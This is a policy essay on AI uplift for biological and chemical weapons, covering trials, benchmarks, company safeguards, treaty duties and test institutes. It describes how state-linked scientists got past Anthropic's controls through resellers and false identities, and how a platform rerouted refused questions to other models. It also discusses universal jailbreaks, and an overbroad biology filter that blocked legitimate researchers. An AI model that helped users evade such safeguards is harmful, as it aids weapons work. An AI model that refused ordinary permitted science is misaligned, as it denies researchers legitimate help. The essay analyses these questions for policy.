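Terrorists still struggle to turn toxins into working weapons. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up a plot in which a doctor and two younger accomplices allegedly tried to produce the toxin ricin in a flat, under the direction of a handler from Islamic State's regional branch. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, sees the plot as a sign of both this difficulty and the lasting appeal of toxins to terrorists.

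### Planning an attack on paper

Mouton and colleagues ran one of the earliest experiments on uplift, described in RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Teams of experts played malicious non-state actors and planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *AI ramps up threat of low cost biological weapons* reports that there were a dozen teams of three, and that each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks.

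Judges then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made without one, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. With so few teams, a gap that small is no evidence that the models helped or hindered anyone.

A more basic problem was that the exercise did not closely match the threat officials feared. Most of the people playing terrorists knew a good deal about biology or language models, so they were not the people a chatbot was supposed to help most. Two teams knew little about either but had experience planning operations. The rules also excluded printed books and the dark web, which a real attacker could use, and nobody had to make anything.

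In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March, Walsh (2024) warned against treating either the result or a similar finding from OpenAI's own trial as conclusive. He thought the two studies were more useful as guides to designing better ones. That advice looks sound, given how quickly the models changed. RAND's result provides some evidence about chatbots in 2023 but very little about their successors.

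### From test scores to novices at a computer

By 2025 the models had become much better at biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers released that April, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of which require interpreting an image. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent.

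This result was striking because the questions were meant to test knowledge that is hard to find in a textbook. But the test didn't involve novices. Experts wrote the questions in their own vocabulary, and the model answered them directly. A novice might not know which question to ask, might leave out an important detail, and might not notice a wrong answer. The score also doesn't measure whether a novice could carry out the advice by hand.

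*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) dealt with part of this problem by putting people back into the test, in two groups of novices. Ten people from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each. The questions came from eight existing benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

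The fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier comes from this study, and it counters the objection that beginners can't get expert knowledge out of a model. However, the written questions depended on only ten people. The study also measured how well novices can find out what an expert would say, and a correct answer on a benchmark doesn't show that they could make an experiment work.

### Novices in the laboratory

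The best evidence on practical work is the randomised trial of 153 novices introduced at the start, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier public studies of laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.

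The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone attended a four-hour class on using language models before learning which group they were in. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help available to someone who had got past that safeguard.

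Participants had five tasks that together imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless one. They received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but nobody showed them how to do the work.

Only four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), and only five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The clearest sign that models helped was in growing human cells, where 69 per cent of people succeeded with a model and 55 per cent without. That difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard in the full group, but it was among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. People with models also completed this task about six days sooner.

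Participants with models also tended to get further in the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached them was larger in the group with models. When the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

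The transcripts suggest why the benefit was so limited. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA assembly task they often got sequences and supplies wrong, and novices were poorly equipped to notice. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Over the weeks, the group with models became less confident that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

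In a survey accompanying the trial, subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group to complete the central tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit, though the pooled estimate makes a very large one unlikely for these models and users.

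The study also differed from a real attempt in ways that could have made the task easier or harder. The researchers supplied the materials and laboratory and simplified some of the work, but gave participants only eight weeks. Paid students who could stop at any time may have been less persistent than someone committed to a cause. The AI developers' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board. The forum's members might welcome a finding of small uplift, but the people who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from, so it is hard to see how a funder could have influenced them.

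### How much comfort the sceptics can take

Considerable evidence supports the view that the uplift from AI is small. RAND's planners gained nothing measurable, and novices in a laboratory gained a little at most. The experts who predicted a large effect in the laboratory were wrong. Much of the alarm came from test scores, and Hong and colleagues show that a model's score can be a poor predictor of what a beginner will achieve with it.

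More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, which is awkward for sceptics, who often argue that tacit knowledge will keep amateurs out whatever a chatbot tells them. Growing cells was supposed to be a good example, because it needs sterile technique and an eye for whether cells are healthy. The barrier was lower than the experts had assumed, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The same experts had underestimated how difficult it would be to assemble DNA and produce a virus, so their judgement of which skills protect the public was unreliable.

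The evidence is also quickly becoming outdated. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, a few days before the trial ended, and all three developers have since replaced the models participants used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because later models make fewer of the errors that held participants back and people are getting better at using models. Software that guides users through a procedure or connects a model to automated equipment could also change the result.

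Anthropic's tests had clearly shown that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. In September 2026 the company said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. This does not show that they can help, and it concerns experts rather than the novices in the 2025 trial. But a sceptic who relies on that trial is using evidence about models that few people now use.

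### Attempts the companies have disclosed

Experiments can show how a model might help an attacker, but not who is trying to get that help. AI companies had published almost nothing on that subject until 2026. Anthropic's September report describes five cases of worrying biological work on its service, and the company said it knew of no earlier disclosure of this kind by a private company.

All five cases involve working scientists rather than known terrorists or amateurs, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. At least four of the cases were connected to a state. One involved a grant application for work at a military research institute that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Another involved a state-associated laboratory's application to study the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Two more concerned state-supported programmes on venoms and toxins.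 In the fifth case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but it can also produce the knowledge or the organism needed to start one.

Anthropic does not offer its service in the places where these people worked, so they reached Claude through resellers, disguised connections and false identities. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind one resale platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then set it up to send other companies' more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

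The safeguards had mixed results. They blocked the original requests about the mosquito-borne virus, and they kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, where the company thinks the help was mostly clerical. But Claude drafted the smallpox-family application in about an hour, and the safeguards did little to hinder the work on toxins. Anthropic says this was by design. It had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these users were experts working on something new. Because the safeguards followed the official threat model so closely, people it didn't cover could often get past them.

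Anthropic chose its five most notable cases, so they don't represent everyone who tries. A crude request from an amateur that a classifier blocked at once would probably not have been among them. The company says that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject. In the same report, it accuses Chinese competitors of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts, and evidence that foreign institutions evade its controls supports its case for tighter ones. In a wider search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

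Google has published less about real users. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026) explains how staff work out who might misuse a model and how, test for it, add safeguards and monitor use. It also lists help for outside groups that detect and respond to outbreaks. It describes no actual attempts at misuse. Google may have found none, or it may prefer to tell governments privately.

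The disclosures are useful partly because no treaty body could have made them. An inspector who visited these laboratories might have seen ordinary equipment and a plausible research plan, while the company could read the users' drafts, questions and instructions to keep certain details vague. But the company learned about these people only because they used its product.

### The law on private attackers

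International law required governments to deal with private attackers long before ChatGPT. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges members to prevent biological weapons as well as prohibit them, so a government that only punishes people after an attack has not fully met its obligation.

Security Council Resolution 1540 also binds the few states outside the BWC, and it covers nuclear and chemical weapons as well as biological ones. States must pass laws that also cover accomplices who assist or pay for an attempt. They must also control "related materials", which include equipment and technology covered by a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list. In 2016 the Council called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology in carrying out these duties.

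A government could therefore have presented a law on testing AI models as meeting both duties. It could also have put the most dangerous models on a control list, which would have brought them within the resolution's definition. The treaty route remains possible even when the attacker is a private person.

Neither the American nor the British government has publicly explained why it made so little use of these duties, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most convincing is that neither government needed them. Congress and Parliament could already regulate companies on their own territory, and an international obligation would have given them another justification but no new power. Both countries also had the criminal laws that the two texts most obviously require, Britain since 1974 and America since 1989. The American law punishes people who knowingly develop a biological weapon or knowingly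 help a foreign state or an organisation to do so. A company that releases a general-purpose model does not know which of its millions of users wants to build a weapon. To cover such a company, governments would have had to regulate developers directly, and they had already chosen to start with promises.

The resolution is also poorly suited to setting detailed rules, because it leaves each state to decide what its laws should contain. A committee of the Council's 15 members collects reports on what states have done and helps match those that need assistance with those that offer it, but it can't penalise anyone. A new resolution with specific duties on AI would have needed the consent of Russia and China, and Russia's 2022 complaint about laboratories in Ukraine suggested that a joint text on bioterrorism would be hard to agree.

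These reasons were stronger in 2023 than they are now. When nearly all the best models were American, a duty on other governments to control their developers would have changed little. Now anyone can download capable Chinese models. American companies' promises don't cover those models, but China is bound by both Article IV and Resolution 1540. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Chan proposes that the United States and China agree to set common limits on the information models may provide about biological and chemical weapons. Otherwise, he warns, attackers will look for the country with the least restrictive models. The resale platform in Anthropic's report was already doing something similar for its scientists, and a terrorist could copy the method.

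Chan also suggests that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse models, as they have sometimes done with drug traffickers and cybercriminals. This would fit well with the existing duties, since both governments have promised to stop private attackers and neither would have to reveal anything about its own military research. Agreeing on who counts as a private attacker would be harder, because a government may call its domestic opponents terrorists.

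### Checks on DNA orders

Screening DNA orders gave governments another way to stop the same people, at a later stage. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus but has no sample may have to order pieces of its DNA from a company that screens its orders. A state programme can make its own DNA or use samples it already holds, so screening mainly affects people with fewer resources.

These checks work the same way whether the buyer learned what to order from Claude, a downloaded Chinese model, a textbook or YouTube. They also apply at a stage that the laboratory trial left out. Hong and colleagues gave their participants the DNA, which a novice outside the trial would have had to persuade a supplier to provide.

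President Biden's order included both approaches. Besides setting rules on AI models, it directed the White House science office to write a framework for screening DNA orders, and it directed agencies that fund biological research to require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that follow the framework. This funding condition was firmer than a pledge, but it covered only buyers the government funded.

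The history of this screening makes the later approach to AI look less unusual. The largest DNA suppliers began to coordinate their checks voluntarily in 2009, and the US government followed with guidance in 2010. American officials worried about biological terrorism had therefore relied for more than a decade on private companies to refuse suspicious customers before they asked AI developers to do the same. It is unclear whether anyone in the White House had that example in mind in July 2023, but the same order dealt with both DNA screening and AI.

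AI may make the checks less effective as well as more necessary. Screening works best on sequences that resemble something already on the list, and biological design tools can produce unfamiliar ones. Google DeepMind is trying to adapt SynthID, which places a hidden mark in AI-generated material, so that suppliers can recognise sequences that came from a model. The mark would help only if the designer used a tool that adds it, and anyone can copy and alter many design tools. In a reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon also proposes screening people who want to use advanced DNA-making equipment themselves, since someone who owns a machine has less need of a supplier.

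None of this applies to a plot like the alleged one in India. Ricin comes from a plant, so making it doesn't require ordering DNA, and neither does making sarin or any other chemical weapon. To prevent attacks with these weapons, governments have to rely on controls over ingredients, the police, and the safeguards of whichever chatbot the would-be attacker uses.

### State programmes

Safeguards aimed at amateurs leave state programmes to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The US State Department has said in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia denies having one. State laboratories also have trained staff and years to correct mistakes, which the novices in Cambridge lacked. An AI model that saves such a team a few months may be more dangerous than one that raises an amateur's very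 low chance of success by half. Published laboratory trials have mostly recruited novices, so there is little evidence of how much time a model would save a trained biologist.

Supporters of the focus on non-state actors reasonably reply that developer safeguards are the wrong tool for states, and that other policies, from intelligence to deterrence, should deal with them. A state's experts do not need the basic help that an amateur does. If an American company refuses to help a foreign weapons programme, the programme can train its own model or download one. A government also has territory and leaders that others can threaten, which gives it a reason to hold back that a terrorist cell may not have.

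The reply was stronger when chatbots mostly repeated textbooks. Anthropic's current models can assist with a range of complex research, and state-linked scientists evidently thought Claude was worth considerable trouble to access, even though other models were available. The division between states and private people is also less clear than the argument assumes. Qi Haotian, who contributed to the same collection as Chan, points out that models, data, skilled people and computing services all move between the two. A scientist may work for a civilian institute, buy access from a private reseller and not know what the research is ultimately for. Anthropic compares this with the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where many staff believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

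Anthropic's answer is to reserve its most capable biological help for users whose identity and institution it has checked, rather than rely on classifiers alone. That would protect against more than amateurs, but it would also leave a private company to decide which foreign laboratories are trustworthy. Governments can draw on intelligence agencies for such judgements, and BWC members can formally ask one another to explain suspicious work. The company may hold the best evidence of a laboratory's misconduct, but it has no right to an explanation from the government that funds the laboratory.

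## How company tests and safeguards work

A company that wants to keep dangerous help from some of its users first has to find out what its model can do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is a useful example because the company published detailed figures and then made a decision that the figures did not settle. Most of the figures come from the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its test results.

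At the time, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted safeguards into numbered levels. Level 2 applied to all the company's earlier models and included refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft. A model needed Level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it. Level 4 was for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.

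Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule a danger out from tests that can establish it, and most of its tests are of the first kind. A model that does badly on one of these is probably below the danger threshold, but one that does well may simply be good at tests. Establishing that a model has crossed the threshold takes harder and slower work, usually trials with people.

### Testing Claude Opus 4

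Where it could, Anthropic tested a version of the model without trained refusals, because a refusal would hide what the model knew.

Written questions are the quickest tests to run. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote 33 on biological weapons, and graders compared the model's answers with those of people who held relevant doctorates. Anthropic set its threshold for concern at 27 answers at least as good as the experts'. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, though the company considered the hand grading unreliable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, both models exceeded the threshold, which was the experts' average of 22 per cent. Researchers call such a test saturated, because models now do too well on it for a high score to mean much.

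In two longer exercises, Claude Opus 4 worked through the stages of acquiring a virus with the help of software tools. A score below 50 per cent would have ruled out the danger, and one above 80 per cent would have counted as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Given five attempts at each exercise, it scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the model. They reported a substantially higher risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also said the model made errors serious enough to have caused many attackers to fail. They gave their judgement in a written report, so there was no score to compare with a threshold.

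The test closest to the wording of the threshold was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte scored the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points. The group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent. Every participant made at least one critical error, and the trial, like RAND's earlier exercise, measured planning on paper.

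All these tests concerned biology. Anthropic ran no tests of its own on chemical weapons and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. This supports Sofi's complaint about priorities, at least for this model. For nuclear and radiological risks, the company relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran the tests itself and shared only general results to protect secrets.

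### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Testers can express uplift as a ratio or a difference. If *p₀* is the success rate without the model and *p₁* the rate with it, the ratio is *p₁* ÷ *p₀* and the difference is *p₁* − *p₀*. One model can look more dangerous by ratio and another by difference, as these invented figures show.

| Invented example | Without model | With model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
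|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard task | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points | 30 |
| Moderately hard task | 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 points | 400 |

Someone who looked only at ratios would worry more about the very hard task, although the model adds far more successes on the other task. The ratio also has a maximum that depends on the comparison group's success rate. If 40 per cent of people succeed without help, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5.

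This ceiling affected Anthropic's trial. The company had decided in advance that a ratio of 2.8 or less would indicate acceptable risk, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a difference of at least 80 points, would indicate significant additional risk. But the internet group scored 25 per cent, so even a perfect score with Claude would have produced a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points. Both fall short of the thresholds for significant risk, so only the 2.8 threshold could affect the decision.

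Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, within the acceptable limit, but the margin was thin for such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the limit.

The figures are also average marks, not success rates. Nobody in any group produced a plan without a critical error, so if that were the test of success, the difference between groups would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Anthropic reasonably gave credit for partial progress, since a real attacker might correct a mistake. But nobody knows how earning 2.53 times as many marks would change a real attacker's chances of success. The company said it relied on a probabilistic model to estimate this.

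### The decisions of 2025

The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was mixed. Results from the uplift trial and Deloitte's 33 questions were within their safety thresholds, but those from the Virology Capabilities Test and one of the longer virology exercises were not. The specialists had found new dangers and serious errors. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some outside testers thought the model qualitatively different from any they had tried.

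Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It did not claim that the model had done so, and it said it might remove the protections if further study showed they were unnecessary. It had also decided after its previous release to have the safeguards ready early, partly to practice running them. It released Claude Sonnet 4, whose ratio was 1.70, under Level 2, so the tests did lead to different treatment for different models.

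The reasoning is sound, because unnecessary safeguards annoy some customers but can be switched off, whereas a company cannot undo an attack. But the precaution also cost Anthropic fairly little, since it could still sell the model. A company's willingness to add a filter when it is unsure of the risk is therefore weak evidence that it would cancel a release for the same reason.

Two months later OpenAI made a similar choice about a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, places this version in the High category for biology and chemistry under the company's Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it could give the help that defines that category. Both companies strengthened their safeguards without being sure that their models were that capable. OpenAI's category included chemistry from the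 start, while Anthropic's new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.

### Layers of protection

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, but a student and an attacker may make the same request for information about a virus. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes an alternative called safe completion. The model may discuss a subject in general terms and leave out details that someone could act on, rather than judging the user's intent and then answering fully or not at all. OpenAI reports that this made answers to such ambiguous requests safer than those of o3, an earlier model trained to refuse.

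Some users look for a jailbreak, a way of writing requests that gets around a model's training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because its experts think an attacker would need help many times over a long period. For the same reason, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the new safeguards are not meant to withhold single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

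Classifiers form the next layer. Anthropic's are separate language models that read each request, and each answer as it is written, and can stop an answer partway. To train them, Anthropic wrote rules that divided uses of the main model into forbidden, clearly harmless, and permissible but close to the danger, then used the rules to generate artificial examples of each. The extra computing makes the main model moderately more expensive to run.

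Developers let some users past the filters after checking their accounts. In 2025 Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it already knew, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had kept to its rules. By late 2026 the company was selling the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable, with strict filters, and to vetted customers as Claude Mythos, with looser ones. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply for access through a verification programme. OpenAI limits its biology research model to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

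Monitoring catches some of what the filters miss. Slower, more accurate systems review conversations afterwards, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default. The company also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. It aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery, so an attacker who finds a jailbreak first may have that long to use it.

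None of these measures helps if someone steals the model's parameters and runs a private copy. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the parameters. The files are so large that copying them out would take a long time, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft. In 2025 these defences were mainly meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, and a foreign intelligence service might still have got through.

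### Why a good filter blocks so many biologists

A filter that looks for something rare can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones, even when its error rates are low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company receives a million requests about biology in a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. If its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the legitimate ones, it will block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones that day.

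| Invented example | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

The company blocks about 105 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so more than 99 per cent of the people it stops have done nothing wrong. A higher detection rate would hardly change this, since the company misses only five harmful requests. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly block about 1,000 requests instead of 9,999.

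The false alarms are also unevenly distributed, because a virologist's ordinary work may look much more like an attack than a student's exam revision does. Suppose 20,000 of the legitimate requests come from people who study dangerous pathogens, and the classifier blocks 30 per cent of those requests. That accounts for 6,000 of the 9,999 false alarms, and the false alarm rate for everyone else is only 0.4 per cent. The company can truthfully report an overall rate of 1 per cent while blocking 30 per cent of requests from the researchers who might develop a vaccine.

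The five missed requests matter less than they seem to if each one gets past the filter by chance. Someone who needs three answers in a row would then get all three about once in 8,000 tries (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). That calculation doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, because whatever gets the first request past the filter probably gets the others past it too. Companies therefore concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks and worry less about an occasional miss.

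Anthropic faced this trade-off in 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that caught almost every question about biology and passed it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained the classifier in August and reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent. People could then ask about their laboratory results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unusable for professional biology.

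Anthropic defended its filter with the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. The same request could come from someone working on a medicine or on a poison. The company also admitted that it could have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months to wait for a more precise filter. It chose to release the model sooner and let much of the burden fall on biologists. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the company is setting up an access programme with the US government for researchers who need the stronger models.

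### What the tests show in late 2026

By September 2026, tests that had left some doubt about Claude Opus 4 offered little reassurance about its successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 81 and 87 per cent on the two long virology exercises, both above the threshold, and 58 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic still finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model can significantly help a novice make a known weapon, but it assumes the model can and applies the safeguards.

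The harder judgement now concerns novel weapons, where the potential attackers are well-resourced teams. Specialists developed scenarios with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had few safeguards, then rated its help from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). No one gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

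In a defensive exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which team had written which plan, and a team without a specialist produced the most innovative one. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the language model.

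Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for novel weapons because the model rarely had original ideas, presented guesses as established figures, and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. These reasons are plausible, but developers are trying to remove those weaknesses. In June, Anthropic had called the same judgement about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company put extra restrictions on advanced biology in both models, even though it had judged both to be below the threshold.

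*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the verdict but criticises the evidence. It estimates that fewer than ten experts may have done the ratings, with only three for chemistry. An average means little when one of those three gives a 0 and the other two give much higher marks. The reviewers also object to an automated test that compared the model with people at designing genetic sequences. The model had about $50 of computing, while the people had two or three hours, which the reviewers value at $150 to $250 an hour. The model might have done better with a larger budget, which a determined attacker would be willing to pay for.

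OpenAI also continues to use thresholds. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra widely in September, although it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber attacks, the highest in its framework. Evidently, the company will release a model with a high rating if it thinks its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If that holds for biology, better training could allow the model to help some legitimate users whom a filter would otherwise block.

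### Anthropic rewrites its policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause the development and deployment of models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in early 2026. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

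Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, one of which came from its biological testing. The company had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which they passed most of the quick tests but nobody could show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that the company supported did not resolve the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic could still take precautions itself, but this uncertainty was a poor argument for asking others to do the same.

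The other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness, and that the highest security levels might be impossible for one company to reach. RAND had judged that defence against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, and the same problem makes arms control hard without an agreement among rivals. But the policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would be expensive, and Anthropic gave up its promise before anyone had seen whether it would keep it.

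Anthropic remains firmly committed to maintaining protections against known chemical and biological weapons that are at least as strong as those of May 2025. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. It will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as binding. Some stronger commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

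Critics had accused the company of weakening its promises well before this, including in a May 2025 post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The policy has kept changing, with four more versions between April and July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes so fast, but it makes the thresholds hard to follow. In February, a model met the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. The September system card describes the threshold as the ability to replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The later definition is more precise, but a model can help a great deal without replacing such a specialist. The later definition is also easier to reconcile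 with the company's June statement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but was still below the threshold.

### How the frameworks rate

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, compares 12 companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each policy against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve considerably by making commitments that others have already made.

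All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they would accept. Many describe the limit with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which an outsider cannot measure. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several judge their risks relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

The scores are based on what a company has written down, which may be more or less than what it does, and they measure whether a commitment exists more than whether it is good. They also predate Anthropic's February revision. SaferAI's researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, whereas other industries have had decades to learn from accidents.

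Anthropic's February policy also argues for leaving the details open. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it would rather require a developer to make a strong argument that its model is safe. This is a fair answer to complaints about vague thresholds, given how badly the fixed tests have aged, but it doesn't explain the lack of auditors. The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median company scored 20 per cent and the best practices combined would score 75. A company can appoint someone who can challenge its executives without any advance in biology or computer science.

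Flexible arguments also depend more on who judges them. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading companies. Its own policy calls for outside experts, chosen by the company, to review some risk reports with few or no redactions. In February it said that none of its current models yet required such a review, though it had begun trial runs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has since reported on one of the risk reports, and it also helped write several of the biology tests Anthropic relies on.

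## What government test institutes add

When Anthropic sends a risk report out for review, it picks the reviewers. The United States and Britain each set up an institute to test the same models on the government's behalf, but the institutes can do so only if the developer gives them access.

Sunak had already given two reasons for government testing: companies should not mark their own homework, and only governments could properly judge risks to national security. The second reason is especially strong for weapons, because someone who has never studied a real weapons programme may be unable to tell whether a model's advice would work. Many of the people who could are in defence laboratories and intelligence agencies, and much of what they know is secret. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out how the US institute, under its latest name,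 should draw on these experts. The institute leads the unclassified tests and develops methods with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.

Neither reason explains why governments set up test institutes instead of inspectorates, since inspectors could also use secret knowledge. The most likely explanation is that inspectors would have had no rule to enforce. OPCW inspectors check a plant against its declaration and the treaty's lists of chemicals. In 2023 no law or treaty limited what a model could help someone do, and officials did not know where the limit should be. A test institute could start working that out at once, with whatever access companies would give it. This explanation is an inference from the institutes' later work, but it fits chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

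### From Bletchley Park to two institutes

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, a group of mostly allied governments agreed with leading AI companies that governments would help test new models, before and after release, for dangers including those to national security. The agreement was not legally binding and did not include China, but it influenced the institutes more than the declaration that a larger group, including China, had signed the day before.

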